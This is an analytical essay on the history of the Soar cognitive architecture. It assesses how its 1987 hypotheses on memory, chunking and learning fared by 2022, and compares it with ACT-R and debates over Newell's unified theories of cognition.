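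By 1991 a version of Soar called Robo-Soar was controlling a robot. Langley (2017), in *Progress and Challenges in Research on Cognitive Architectures*, counts this as an early success but notes that Robo-Soar needed new modules that were "arguably" not part of the core theory. By 2022 the connection to the world was part of the decision cycle itself, which now begins with an input phase and ends with an output phase. In 1987 productions could only add to working memory. Now, if a production proposes that a robot move forward because its path is clear, and someone steps into the path, Soar withdraws the proposal. Researchers have used Soar to control more than 20 kinds of real robot.

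The builders added two memories for facts and another system for space and vision. Laird illustrates how the three work together with an agent that James Boggs programmed. A person tells the agent to imagine the word "WOW" and turn it upside down. The spatial-visual system, which handles images and three-dimensional models, rotates the picture and recognises "MOM". The person then asks when the agent last saw Mom's sister. Semantic memory, which stores facts, supplies the aunt's identity, and episodic memory, which records the agent's own experiences, supplies the most recent meeting.

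An agent searches semantic memory with a cue, or partial description, such as the colour, brand or size of a particular dustbin. Soar automatically saves an episode at the end of each decision, and an agent that has retrieved one can then retrieve what happened before or after it. But facts enter semantic memory only when the agent deliberately stores them or a programmer loads them beforehand, so Soar has only partly solved the problem of acquiring facts from the world.

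In 2010, 23 years after the forecast, Soar's memories for facts and events were still recent extensions and the group had not yet released its imagery system, according to *30th Soar workshop*, whose writer warns that inexperience may have led to misunderstandings. Sam Wintermute had used the imagery system in an agent that learned to play Frogger and two other Atari games, and the agent learned much better with imagery than without. Laird gave a talk on how the new parts could help an agent predict the effects of its actions, a job usually left to the programmer.

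Soar still has a gap in analogy. In 1987 it had used a simple kind of analogy on one task, solving a related problem and transferring the solution. In 2022 Laird left analogy out of the capabilities he rated, and wrote that the group assumed it would come from knowledge, without special support in the architecture. Langley is less sure that knowledge is enough. He imagines a story in which John wants a raise and tells his boss that he knows where she went when she told her husband she was working late. To see that this is a threat, a reader has to assume things the story leaves out. A production fires only when all its conditions match, so missing information stops it. Langley therefore thinks architectures may need some form of partial matching, perhaps through analogy. The title of a 2020 paper on the Soar group's list mentions an "analogical concept memory", so at least some researchers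 close to Soar were considering a new part for the architecture.

### The 1987 hypotheses and the Soar of 2022

Laird and colleagues ended their paper with eleven hypotheses about the architecture of a general intelligence. The table compares the first ten with Laird's 2022 description of Soar, and the next section covers the eleventh, which is about learning.

| Hypothesis in 1987 | Soar in 2022 |
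|---|---|
| A general intelligence must be a symbolic system | Mostly symbolic, but with images and 3D models in the spatial-visual system |
| A symbolic goal system maintains control | Kept |
| All declarative knowledge has one elementary representation | Kept for working, semantic and episodic memory, but not for spatial and visual information |
| Problem spaces organise all goal-directed behaviour | Soar still searches, but its decision procedure selects only operators, not problem spaces or states |
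| Productions are the right way to encode all long-term knowledge | Dropped |
| Any decision can become the object of a subgoal | Kept |
| All goals arise from impasses | Kept for subgoals, though agents can also store long-term goals in semantic memory |
| Any amount of knowledge can influence any decision | Kept, with numerical preferences added |
| Weak methods, which are general ways of searching that need little knowledge, are the basic methods of intelligence | Search is one response to missing knowledge, alongside recalling facts or events and asking a person |
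| Weak methods arise directly from knowledge of the task | Kept |

Soar is not generally intelligent, so a hypothesis could survive in Soar and still be false of general intelligence. The table can only show where the builders changed their minds. They kept nearly all of their hypotheses about goals and subgoals. Laird now prefers the word "substate" to "subgoal", but an impasse still creates one, and Soar still uses this same mechanism to reason about its own reasoning, whereas some rival architectures have a separate module for this.

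Soar's builders gave up the hypothesis about long-term memory. In 1987 Soar could remember a fact only through a production that put the fact into working memory when its conditions matched, so the production had to specify in advance when the fact would be useful. The attendee at the 2010 workshop compared this kind of access to being involuntarily reminded of something, and semantic memory to a deliberate search. Keeping every fact in working memory was impractical because matching productions against it becomes much slower as it grows. Langley calls the early attempts to write facts as rules "awkward".

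The verdict on the hypothesis is "not met", because the builders added what they had expected to do without. This result is stronger than any in the list of five mechanisms, since the word "all" ruled out a second kind of memory. The firmness is "qualified" because the builders called it a hypothesis. They also knew that it needed testing, and pointed out that other systems built entirely on productions did not learn and so had not tested whether productions could serve as a memory for facts.

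### Whether the additions count against the forecast

The 1987 paper's strongest reservation, on its last page, is that there would be "no assurance that the Soar architecture is complete or stable" until Soar had all the missing capabilities, including the three without a forecast. This is too open-ended to score, but it was good judgement. In 2010 Rosenbloom was trying to use graphical models, a mathematical way of representing probabilities, to build a new layer underneath Soar. In 2022 Laird rated Soar on fifteen capabilities and gave it eight "yes", five "partial" and two "no". He added that after forty years it still felt as if essential elements were missing. Papers from 2025 on the group's list are about integrating vision with symbols in Soar, and others, up to 2026, propose adding metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, to an outline of the mind that Soar shares with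 ACT-R.

Soar's builders thought they had most of the architecture, but they didn't claim the design was finished, and they said why they might be wrong. They knew this when they wrote the forecast about the five mechanisms, and still chose "most" and "without major extension". Their reservation affects how firmly they stated the forecast, but not whether it came true.

A defender of Soar can also say that adding modules is how such research progresses, a view Langley holds. His examples of progress in the field include the new memories and the connection of architectures to bodies. He points out that early researchers left the body out because they could make great progress without it. Laird likewise says that his group builds agents, discovers their limitations and extends the theory. This is a reasonable way to do science, and better than refusing to add a memory for facts because of something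 the group wrote in 1987. But the fact that the additions improved Soar doesn't show that its builders had expected to need them.

If builders respond to every failure by adding a module, it is also hard to say what would count against an architecture. The distinction between architecture and knowledge is less clear than it looks, so it may not settle the question. Even in 1987, Soar came with 52 productions of general knowledge about how to handle impasses. Soar's builders described these as an adjunct to the architecture, but without them or some other knowledge of the task, Soar could fall into an endless series of impasses. Langley leaves open whether the missing abilities will require new architecture or only new knowledge, and Laird is similarly unsure about common sense. This is why the table of five mechanisms includes an "unknown". The uncertainty doesn't affect the verdict on long-term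 memory, because the builders themselves decided that they needed new architecture for it.

Soar's builders could have known in 1987 that it might need a separate memory for facts. Anderson's ACT had one from its first versions, and Laird and colleagues named ACT\* among the systems it was especially important to compare with Soar. They had a working alternative in a psychology department on Newell's own campus, but chose to see how far productions alone would take them.

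## The expectation that one learning mechanism would be enough

Soar's builders kept learning mechanisms to a minimum, as they did memories. The last of the eleven hypotheses in the 1987 paper is that chunking "is the general learning mechanism", and Laird and colleagues add that Soar relies on it "for all learning". They were therefore claiming both that chunking can learn whatever a general intelligence has to learn and that the architecture needs no other learning mechanism. These claims have to be judged separately, because a mechanism can be useful in every kind of task and still not do all the learning.

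Rosenbloom and Newell first used chunking to explain how people get faster with practice, and the group built it into Soar in early 1984. In *Chunking in Soar*, Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell (1985) still described their work as "an approach to the construction of" a general learning mechanism. In *Varieties of Learning in Soar*, Steier, Laird and colleagues (1987) recall that the group came to treat chunking as sufficient for all learning "at first tentatively, but then with increasing commitment". They had not tried to test this definitively, because nobody had a sound enough list of the kinds of learning to test it against. The firmness of this expectation is "qualified", since the builders called the idea a hypothesis and admitted they did not know chunking's limits.

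### How chunking turns reasoning into a rule

Soar sets a subgoal only when it reaches an impasse, so every subgoal gives it something to learn. While working on the subgoal, Soar records each production that adds something to working memory and the items that production matched. Once there is a result, chunking works backwards through this record.

Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, give a schematic example. Working memory holds six items, A to F, when the impasse occurs. During the subgoal, one production uses A and B to add G. Two more use C, D, E and F to add H and I. A fourth uses H and I to add J, which resolves the impasse.

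J came from H and I. Neither existed before the impasse, so chunking traces them back to C, D, E and F, which existed before it. The new production adds J whenever C, D, E and F are present. G contributed nothing to the result, so A and B don't appear in the rule. Early versions of chunking included everything that any production had matched during the subgoal, even on paths that failed, which made the rules too specific.

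Chunking then replaces the labels of particular objects with variables. Soar gives each new object a new label, so a rule containing the old labels would almost never apply again.

Suppose that Soar is solving the eight puzzle and has no production for recognising a good first move. In a subgoal, it tries moving the 6 down and gives the move a score of 1. Soar traces this score back to three facts: a tile is next to the empty cell, the empty cell is where that tile belongs, and the task is the eight puzzle. No production tested the number on the tile, so the new rule does not include it. From then on, Soar gives a score of 1 to any move that puts a tile into its proper cell, without setting a subgoal.

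Soar examined 20 positions to solve one eight-puzzle problem without chunking and 15 with it, because rules learned from the first few moves helped with later ones. When Soar solved the same problem again, it examined 10.

### R1-Soar and the difference between repeated and new tasks

The most impressive figures come from R1-Soar, the program for configuring minicomputers. To make it, Soar's builders first rebuilt about 16 per cent of R1, an expert system of about 3,300 rules that decided, for example, where each module should go, given the limits on power and cabling. They then switched chunking on and repeated the small job that they had earlier shortened with hand-written productions.

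| Hand-written productions for choosing operators | Decisions without learning | Decisions while learning | Productions learned | Decisions on a rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,731 | 485 | 59 | 7 |
| 2 | 243 | 111 | 14 | 7 |
| 10 | 150 | 90 | 12 | 7 |

Without learning, the program with no hand-written guidance needed almost half an hour at about one decision a second. With chunking on, it made 72 per cent fewer decisions on its first attempt because parts of the job recurred. On the rerun it made only the seven decisions that the job requires when Soar never has to search. Chunking required many more productions than hand-written guidance did, which Laird and colleagues attribute to the learned rules being more specific.

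The larger test gave fifteen typical orders to a version that covered about 25 per cent of R1. Soar went through all fifteen five times, with chunking on only for the second and fourth passes. It kept what it learned from one order to the next. In this test it learned "bottom-up", making a rule only from a subgoal that had not needed subgoals of its own.

On the first learning pass, Soar took 14 per cent fewer decisions than before. On the next pass, with chunking off but the new rules in place, the reduction was 49 per cent. The second learning pass brought no further reduction while it ran, but afterwards the reduction reached 84 per cent. One order, for eleven components, took 124 decisions at first, then 58 and finally 9.

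The savings of 49 and 84 per cent were on orders that Soar had already completed, and a program that simply stored its answers would also do very well on a rerun. Only the first learning pass used orders that Soar had not yet learned from, and most of the 14 per cent saving there came from repetition within each order. Learning from earlier orders made little difference to later ones and sometimes slowed them down, because an overgeneral rule sent the search the wrong way. Laird and colleagues partly blame the hand-written productions, many of which tested for a particular number where they could have compared two values. They also point out that a rule made from a high-level subgoal covers so much of one job that it may never apply to another.

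Other programs show the same difference. Cypress-Soar, which designed sorting algorithms, made 90 to 97 per cent fewer decisions when it designed the same algorithm again, but only 10 to 20 per cent fewer when it designed a different one. In the eight puzzle, practice on a different problem reduced the number of positions from 20 to 16.

The one exception was the eight puzzle. After three well-chosen practice problems, Soar had learned the whole of Korf's table, which solves the puzzle from any starting position. But Soar's builders had first divided the puzzle into an ordered series of smaller goals and supplied the better description of the board. Chunking could generalise widely if people set up the problem well, and a general intelligence would have to set up problems itself.

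### What chunking had and had not learned by 1987

Steier and colleagues reviewed everything the group had tried with chunking, and much of it went beyond speeding up a search. Soar learned to do the eight puzzle and the missionaries-and-cannibals puzzle from descriptions in simplified English. It first stored the description, then interpreted it step by step, and chunking turned each interpretation into a production. The resulting productions were nearly identical to what a programmer would have written. This was six years before Instructo-Soar, though the description had to spell out the operators and the initial, desired and illegal states.

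In simple algebra, Soar could prompt a person for help when it could not choose its next step. The person could either name the right operation, which Soar would check before learning from it, or set an easier problem whose solution carried over. Chunking also reproduced the human practice curve, with large gains at first and smaller ones later, in a model of a psychology experiment in which people press buttons to match a row of lights.

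The group concluded that Soar's learning varied because its problem solving varied, so Soar did not need a special mechanism for each kind of learning. This was a serious argument for the hypothesis, because chunking had reproduced several results that other researchers had obtained only with purpose-built programs. But most of the examples were small, and the group had designed the problem spaces where the learning took place.

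Steier and colleagues also listed what chunking had not yet been shown to do. The list included complex analogies and new representations, which Laird and colleagues also counted as missing. Steier and colleagues added learning in systems with more than a thousand rules, learning from having run out of things to try, and transferring knowledge from one problem space to another.

The group could explain why Soar had difficulty learning from running out of things to try. Suppose Soar compares the numbers in a set one at a time to find the highest. It detects that it has compared them all when it has nothing left to do. A correct rule would have to include the reasons why no other production fired, and working these out would take far too long. Chunking leaves them out, so the rule it produces is too general and may name the wrong number next time. The 2022 version of chunking is meant to prevent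 such errors.

### When learned rules slow the system down

Until the late 1980s the group measured learning mostly by counting decisions, which left out the time spent matching productions against working memory. *Some Chunks Are Expensive* (Tambe and Newell, 1988) found that this time could rise sharply after learning. Tambe and colleagues then measured how learning changed both the number of decisions and the match time in eight tasks. In the table, a number above 1 is an improvement, and the last column is roughly the product of the other two.

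| Task | Reduction in number of actions | Change in speed per action | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms | 11.59 | 0.89 | 10.27 |
| Water jug | 9.13 | 0.57 | 5.22 |
| Monkey and bananas | 6.20 | 0.83 | 5.16 |
| Farmer | 11.09 | 0.45 | 5.04 |
| Eight puzzle | 6.53 | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| Grid | 13.54 | 0.06 | 0.85 |
| Two queens | 5.21 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Magic square | 6.59 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

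Soar learned only five new rules for filling in a magic square. Afterward, it needed less than a sixth as many actions as before, but each action took 25 times as long, so the whole task took four times as long.

Some rules take this much work to match because they contain variables that can match in many ways. Tambe and colleagues give the example of a rule that looks for a route of two steps from the current position. If point B connects to C, D and E, and both C and D connect to A, the matcher has to try all three points to find the two routes to A. The work multiplies with each further step, so if every point has three onward connections, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible routes of ten steps. A problem solver with some knowledge of the area can ignore most of them, but the matcher is a fixed process that cannot use such knowledge. Chunking can therefore replace a well-guided search with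 a blind one. In the worst case the matching is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case.

Tambe and colleagues knew of only these four cases, among several dozen Soar tasks, of rules that took a lot of computation to match. They proposed a simpler language for writing rules, in which the computation needed to match a rule could grow only in proportion to the rule's length. Programmers using it would have to describe some tasks in a more roundabout way.

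This did not help with another cause of slowness. Even when each rule takes little time to match, matching a very large number of them can be slow. Doorenbos (1995), in *Production Matching for Large Learning Systems*, tested several Soar programs that each learned at least 100,000 rules. One program in *Matching 100,000 Learned Rules* had learned 113,938, more than any earlier AI system. With Rete, the standard matching method, matching time grew in proportion to the number of rules. Doorenbos's version, Rete/UL, disconnects parts of the matching network while they cannot produce a match. It greatly reduced the slowdown in all the test systems and removed it in some.

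These programs also showed that chunking could work in systems that were very large, at least in number of rules. Laird now reports that Soar can hold millions of rules and still respond in real time, and that the benefits of chunking far outweigh its drawbacks. The slowdown was a serious engineering problem, but it does not count against the hypothesis, because the builders overcame it without giving up chunking.

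### Learning facts by chunking alone

A harder problem for the hypothesis was how Soar could learn a fact that someone had just told it. Chunking takes a rule's conditions from whatever the subgoal used. If Soar simply copies a new object from working memory, the object becomes a condition of the rule, so Soar can recall the object only when it is already in working memory.

The builders found a way around this called data chunking. Soar had a problem space in which it could construct any possible object from pieces it already had. When it encountered a new object, it built a copy there, and chunking turned that construction into a rule that could produce the object later, when it was no longer present. To separate objects it had encountered from those it could only construct, Soar let all the learned rules fire and treated the impasse that followed as a signal to stop recalling.

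Steier and colleagues took this as proof that Soar could learn facts, but they had shown it only in simple tests of recognition and recall. In the same year, Laird and colleagues still listed acquiring facts from the outside world among the things Soar lacked. Data chunking proved that chunking could store a fact, but it turned a simple act of memory into a construction problem. The builders later gave Soar semantic and episodic memories. Episodic memory is a second learning mechanism because it stores events without an impasse or a subgoal.

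### What reinforcement learning added

Nason and Laird published a version of reinforcement learning for Soar in 2005, about twenty years after chunking. It uses productions that give an operator a number estimating the reward that will follow if Soar selects that operator. After each action, Soar adjusts the number using the reward it received and the estimate for its next action.

Laird gives the example of a robot approaching an object, which might have separate rules for driving fast, driving slowly and turning, at different distances and angles. Suppose the estimate for driving fast is 2. The robot drives fast and receives no reward, but the estimate for its next action is 5. If future reward counts for nine-tenths of its value and Soar corrects a tenth of the error each time, the new estimate is 2 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 5 − 2), or 2.25. Over many attempts, the robot comes to prefer whatever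 gets it to the object quickly. Ordinary rules still take priority, so a programmer can forbid collisions from the start and leave only the uncertain choices to learning.

Chunking could not make small changes to a number in an existing production after each attempt, because it only adds productions. It also summarises reasoning the agent has already done, whereas a reward may contain information that reasoning could not have produced. Chunking also relies on the same reasoning leading to the same result next time. Soar's choices are partly random when they are based on numerical estimates, so the architecture doesn't use chunking for subgoals that involve such choices. Laird's group plans to allow it once the agent has enough experience to make the result very likely to be correct.

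A defender of the 1987 hypothesis could object that chunking could always contribute to learning from feedback. That year, the group was working on a model of how children learn to predict which side of a balance beam will go down. The model compared its predictions with what happened, worked out a better way of predicting, and used chunking to store it. But learning this way requires knowledge of how to learn from a mistake. Reinforcement learning needs only a reward and repeated attempts, which made it worth adding to the architecture.

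Chunking and reinforcement learning also work together. In 2011 Laird and others built an agent for Liar's Dice, a game in which players bid on all the dice but can see only some of them. The agent estimated the value of a bid by reasoning about probabilities, chunking stored the estimate in a new rule, and reinforcement learning adjusted the estimate as the agent played.

### The verdicts, and the reply that chunking survives

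The expectation that chunking would be a general learning mechanism is "partly met". Chunking works on any task in which Soar reaches an impasse, and Laird writes that it can learn every type of rule that Soar uses. But the 1987 goal was to learn about every aspect of a task, and in practice chunking did not learn facts, new representations or the value of uncertain actions. Even with its later additions, Soar cannot learn general perceptual categories or predict the effects of its own actions without special preparation. In 1990, when chunking was Soar's only learning mechanism, Newell gave Soar a "yes" for learning from its environment. In 2022 Laird gave it a "partial", explaining that he applied a slightly stricter standard.

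The expectation that chunking would be Soar's only learning mechanism was not met, because the builders added reinforcement learning and episodic learning. Laird and colleagues had written that Soar used chunking "for all learning", and Steier and colleagues had called it sufficient. These claims went further than the 1987 hypothesis, which arguably allows specialised mechanisms beside a "general" one.

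The best argument for the builders is that chunking remains part of Soar after nearly forty years, although their idea that productions could hold all long-term knowledge did not survive. In 2022 the group had just rewritten chunking completely. Soar's newer parts have also given it more uses, because when an agent solves a problem by recalling a fact, remembering an event or imagining a movement, chunking can turn the solution into a rule. This is good evidence that the builders had found something of lasting value, and it supports the first verdict. It has no bearing on the second, since a mechanism can survive because others do what it cannot. By 1990 Newell and Rosenbloom, writing with Tambe, were already making the more careful claim that chunking "can form the basis of a general learning mechanism".

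## The expectation that one theory would come to cover all of cognition

Newell wanted Soar to be a theory of the human mind as well as a route to intelligent machines. In 1987 he gave the William James Lectures at Harvard on unified theories of cognition, and he published a book based on them in 1990. He argued that psychologists were ready to build such theories, and that these should cover everything from pressing a button when a light comes on to solving a mathematics problem.

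### Newell's case for unified theories

In 1973 Newell doubted that psychologists' results would ever fit together. By 1990 he saw the same results as a reason for optimism. In *Précis of Unified theories of cognition*, his summary for a 1992 debate about the book, he wrote that cognitive science had produced a massive number of high-quality regularities and many small theories that revealed important mechanisms. He thought somebody now had to put them together, and that the need for this would only grow.

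Newell's main argument was that each person has only one mind. He granted that it might consist of modules, but said they have to work together to produce behaviour. *Unified Theories of Cognition*, the abstract of a 2015 ICCM symposium, quotes him as writing, "It is one mind that minds them all." A psychologist who studies one part alone can therefore easily get that part wrong. In 1992 Newell complained that theories of short-term memory proposed various limits on it without showing that a person with those limits could still function intelligently. For example, a theory might predict exactly which words people recall from a list but also imply that nobody could follow the plot of a novel. Experiments with word lists would not reveal that such a theory was wrong.

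In *Unified Theories of Cognition and the Role of Soar*, a 1992 chapter, Newell calls Soar "an exemplar" rather than the finished theory, and raises issues that he thought would apply to any candidate for a unified theory. He wanted several candidates, each with researchers who would extend it task by task. The Soar group had already begun extending Soar this way. Lewis, Huffman, John and colleagues (1990) included "Spring 1990" in the title of *Soar as a Unified Theory of Cognition*, perhaps because they expected to publish updates.

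Newell seems to have given no timetable for this work and said little more about timing than that it was "within reach". His expectation that one set of mechanisms could cover all of human cognition gets a verdict, but his call for rival candidates does not, because it was a recommendation. The expectation is rated "qualified" for firmness. His obituary in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, *Allen Newell 1927–1992*, describes the book as exploring "the possibility that the tools are already at hand", which is weaker than saying that they were.

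### How ACT-R remembers

ACT-R was Soar's main rival. It has productions, a declarative memory for facts, and modules for seeing, hearing, speaking and moving the hands. Each module has a buffer, a small store whose contents the productions can check. ACT-R compares all its productions with the buffers at once but, unlike Soar, fires only one at a time. That production can request a fact from memory, shift attention, change the current goal or start a movement.

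Whether ACT-R can retrieve a fact, and how fast, depends on the fact's activation. Most of this comes from how recently and how often the fact has been useful, which ACT-R calculates with the base-level formula:

B = ln(Σ t⁻ᵈ)

Each t is the time since one use of the fact, d is the rate of decay, and Σ means adding up the terms for all the uses. Researchers normally set d to 0.5, so each use contributes one divided by the square root of its age. If someone used a fact 1, 4 and 25 seconds ago, the three uses contribute 1, 0.5 and 0.2. These add up to 1.7, so B is ln(1.7), or about 0.53.

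Anderson reached this formula by asking what a well-designed memory would do. He concluded that it should keep a fact available in proportion to the chance of needing it, and he interpreted B as the logarithm of the odds that the fact is needed now. In the example the odds are 1.7 to 1, or 63 per cent. If the fact goes unused for another 75 seconds, the sum falls to about 0.33, B to −1.12, and the chance to 25 per cent. In ACT-R, retrieval time is proportional to e⁻ᴮ if nothing else affects the activation, so retrieving the fact would then take about five times as long. On this account, forgetting is useful because it clears away facts that have probably stopped being relevant.

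ACT-R then adds activation to facts that are associated with whatever the person is attending to, and to facts that partly match the request. It also adds random noise. The model retrieves the most active fact, which is sometimes the wrong one, and then it makes the kind of mistake people make.

Niels Taatgen's model of how children learn the English past tense shows how much ACT-R could explain with this. Children often use an irregular form correctly at first, then go through a phase of saying things like "gived", and later return to "gave". The model goes through the same stages without anyone correcting its mistakes. At first it can either try to recall the past tense of "give" or recall another pair, such as "live" and "lived", and copy the pattern. With experience, ACT-R turns the copying into a production that adds "-ed". This production works for most verbs, so the model comes to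 rely on it and begins to produce "gived". But every time the model encounters or produces "gave", the sum in the formula gains another term. For common irregular verbs, the model eventually recalls the correct form instead of applying the rule. A rare verb never builds up enough activation for this, which explains why most irregular verbs are common ones.

ACT-R also assigns a time to every step, so any model of a task predicts how long people will take to do it. No ACT-R model can respond to a signal by pressing a button in less than a tenth of a second, or add and multiply at the same time as fast as it can do either alone. Anderson and Lebiere counted such limits as successes, since people seem to have them too. By 2003 their undergraduates were building models that predicted people's response times without adjusting any parameters to fit the data.

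ACT-R was thus most successful at predicting the speed, errors and learning of people doing well-defined tasks. The base-level formula does not represent what a fact means, so it works equally well for sums and verbs but cannot explain how someone understands a story or works out what another person wants.

### The Newell test

In 2003 Anderson and Lebiere published an assessment of how much ACT-R still had to explain. In 1980 and again in 1990, Newell had listed thirteen things a theory of the mind must account for, each time with less than two pages of discussion. Anderson and Lebiere based what they called the Newell test on the 1980 list. They merged two items about physical realisation, rewrote one about symbols and suggested a way of checking each of the resulting twelve.

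They applied it to ACT-R and to classical connectionism, which models the mind as a network of simple units that learns by adjusting the connections between them. Connectionists had shown that a network with no rules could learn to produce errors like "gived".

| Criterion | How to check a theory | ACT-R | Classical connectionism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible behaviour | Can it in principle compute anything, but with human-like failures? | Better | Mixed |
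| Real-time performance | Can it respond as fast as people do? | Best | Worse |
| Adaptive behaviour | Would its behaviour be useful in the real world? | Better | Better |
| Vast knowledge | How does its performance change as its knowledge grows? | Mixed | Worse |
| Dynamic behaviour | Can it cope with a changing environment? | Better | Mixed |
| Knowledge integration | Can it make everyday inferences and analogies? | Mixed | Worse |
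| Natural language | Is it ready to take a language test? | Worse | Better |
| Consciousness | Can it explain what conscious and unconscious processes are for? | Worse | Worse |
| Learning | Does it show the variety of human learning? | Better | Better |
| Development | Can it explain how children's abilities develop? | Worse | Better |
| Evolution | Does it relate to human evolution and to other species? | Worst | Worst |
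| Brain | Do its parts correspond to parts of the brain? | Worse | Best |

Each theory's grades rank its own results against one another. Every theory had to receive one "best", four "better", two "mixed", four "worse" and one "worst", so ACT-R could not pass or fail the test as a whole. ACT-R received "worse" for language and connectionism received "better", but these grades alone do not show which theory handled language better.

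In the comments that came with the grades, Anderson and Lebiere admitted that ACT-R explained little about how the mind evolved and had no developed account of how children's thinking changes. They called its treatment of language "fragmentary" and left open whether it could process language as fast as people do. It had no theory of how people perceive or produce speech, and it lacked adequate mechanisms for recognising objects, mental imagery, emotion and motivation. Nobody had built an ACT-R model of deductive reasoning tasks.

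ACT-R also had serious gaps in some of the areas where it received middling grades. Its models could draw inferences and make analogies, but only in small demonstrations. No model had used nearly as much knowledge as a person has. One researcher had begun loading WordNet, a large dictionary database, into ACT-R as more than 400,000 separate facts, but had not yet analysed the results. This was 27 years after Anderson published the first version of ACT, so working "task by task" had been slow.

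Anderson and Lebiere were assessing their own theory, and they saw the obvious objection to this themselves. At first they gave ACT-R letter grades and did not grade any other theory. After reviewers persuaded them to include connectionism, they switched to ranks because they thought it made no sense to compete with a rival while also awarding the grades. In their reply to the commentators, *Optimism for the future of unified theories* (2004), they repeated that they would not be credible judges of such a contest.

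This solved only part of the problem, since they still chose how to check each criterion and which rival to include. The philosopher Francisco Calvo Garzón called classical connectionism a straw man and argued that newer networks would do better. Another philosopher, Joseph Agassi, thought the exercise premature because nobody understood language or learning well enough to say whether a theory had captured them. Paul Verschure, a neuroscientist in Zurich, was the first other person to use the test, which he applied to his own architecture for controlling robots. The main protection against flattering one's own theory was a fixed quota of low marks, but Verschure did not keep to it. He gave his architecture "best" on three criteria, although the scheme allowed only one, and "worst" on none.

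Taatgen, who had built the past-tense model, made a more basic criticism in *Poppering the Newell test* (2003). He objected that the test encouraged researchers to cover more areas and did too little to exclude theories that make false predictions. A theory could earn credit for language even with poor models of it. Anderson and Lebiere agreed that accurate predictions mattered and suggested giving them half the weight in any final assessment. They had left accuracy out because it was not on Newell's lists, and Newell had left it out because he was writing about what a mind must be able to do.

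### Arguments against one theory for everything

Critics had been attacking the idea of a unified theory since Newell's book appeared. Twenty-six commentators responded to the book in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 1992, and Newell finished his reply before he died that year. Steven Vere, one of the commentators, compared the reception of broad theories to an attack by killer bees, in which the specialists in each field defend it against intruders. He proposed a "cognitive decathlon" as a fairer contest, in which a broad theory would have to beat other broad theories on total score but wouldn't have to beat the best specialized theory in each area.

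Newell thought that behaviourists, who explained behaviour as learned responses to stimuli, had worked with theories that were much too simple. The philosopher Patrick Suppes replied in *Problem spaces, language and connectionism* (1992) that theories consisting only of symbol processing, like Newell's own, were much too simple as well. He also wanted a much fuller comparison between Soar and connectionism than the five pages in Newell's book.

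Newell thought people misunderstood what he meant by symbols. He meant a way of getting at knowledge stored somewhere else, and a symbol in this sense does not have to stand for anything in the world, as a word does. He reasoned that any small region of a brain or computer can hold only a limited amount of knowledge, so a mind that knows a great deal has to spread it out and fetch what it needs. This makes symbols hard to do without, but it leaves open whether they should look like Soar's productions. Anderson and Lebiere thought Newell had confused a mechanism with the ability it was supposed to explain, so they rewrote this item for their test.

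Richard Cooper and Tim Shallice made the most thorough criticism in *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition* (1995). They argued that Newell had not answered the difficulties that had troubled the grand psychological theories of the 1930s. They also raised the problem of irrelevant specification. A program runs only if its author settles every detail, including many that the author may regard as programming conveniences rather than part of the theory. When the program's behaviour matches people's, it is hard to know whether the theory or the conveniences produced the match. Cooper and Shallice called Soar an impressive body of research, but judged that it was poorly specified as a psychological theory and failed as a unified one when they tested it against evidence. They thought unified theories were still possible, but needed rigorous testing and great care about method.

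This problem is especially serious for claims about coverage. To model a new task, a researcher has to add productions for it. If the architecture can run any program, as Soar and ACT-R nearly can, some set of productions will reproduce almost any behaviour. A long list of modelled tasks may therefore reflect the modellers' skill rather than how much the theory explains.

The psychologist Richard Young, with Andrew Howes, had a partial answer. They looked at how closely the added productions agree with what the architecture would have done without them. The architecture deserves most of the credit if it produces most of the behaviour with only a few additions, and little if the additions have to force it into the right behaviour. Young suggested that tasks people find easy should be easy for a good architecture, and tasks they find hard should be hard for it. Anderson and Lebiere accepted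 this as an improvement on their own criterion for flexible behaviour, but noted that nobody had defined exactly when one model agrees with its architecture more than another. Without such a definition, researchers cannot use Young's criterion to score the hundreds of existing models.

Simon, Newell's oldest collaborator, never joined the search for a unified theory. He preferred theories of the middle range, each explaining a family of related tasks. One example is EPAM, a program that he and Feigenbaum used to study how people memorise and recognise things. Anderson and Lebiere remembered him urging researchers to judge the separate mechanisms inside theories and stop comparing the theories as though they were brands. On this view, the base-level formula could be a lasting discovery even if psychologists later abandoned the rest of ACT-R.

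Some connectionists also tried to make their account of one area, such as reading single words, as accurate as possible before moving on. Anderson and Lebiere admitted that it was too early to say which strategy was better, but they bet that separate theories, built without concern for each other, would not fit together afterwards. Newell had made the same argument in 1990, and neither side had yet proved its case.

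The cognitive scientists Yingrui Yang and Selmer Bringsjord argued that the whole programme was dead. They claimed that ACT-R could not represent nested beliefs, such as those of a murder mystery reader who believes that the villain believes that the detective believes something about the villain. They asked in what sense the result would still be ACT-R if its builders attached a separate theory of reasoning to handle such beliefs. They also pointed out that no program could converse as well as a toddler. Chatbots have since weakened this point as evidence against computers in general, but it was a fair description of ACT-R.

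Anderson and Lebiere answered that Yang and Bringsjord had offered nothing like a proof. They answered the question about new parts better in another passage, where they distinguished two senses of "unified". A theory is unitary if it explains everything from the same few principles. It is integrated if it explains how one brain does many different things, whether or not the parts work alike. They wrote that the earlier ACT\* had aimed to be unitary, as Soar did, and that they gave up this aim because it was an obstacle to meeting Newell's criteria. They argued that nobody tries to explain breathing and digestion by the same principles, and that hearing and hand movements may be just as different.

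This is a reasonable position, and Newell's argument about one mind only requires integration. But it makes a unified theory much easier to achieve, because a theory that can add a module for a new task is less likely to fail on it than one that must explain everything with a few principles. ACT-R's builders took most of its perception and movement from EPIC, but they had to redesign the central parts of the architecture to fit. That is better evidence of integration than if they had added the modules without changing the rest.

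### How much of cognition the theories came to cover

Newell wanted rival candidates for a unified theory, and there are now many, with 84 architectures in Kotseruba and Tsotsos's survey. But that does not mean any of them covers the mind, and in 2015 the organisers of the anniversary symposium were still calling unified theories "a vision" and "a quest".

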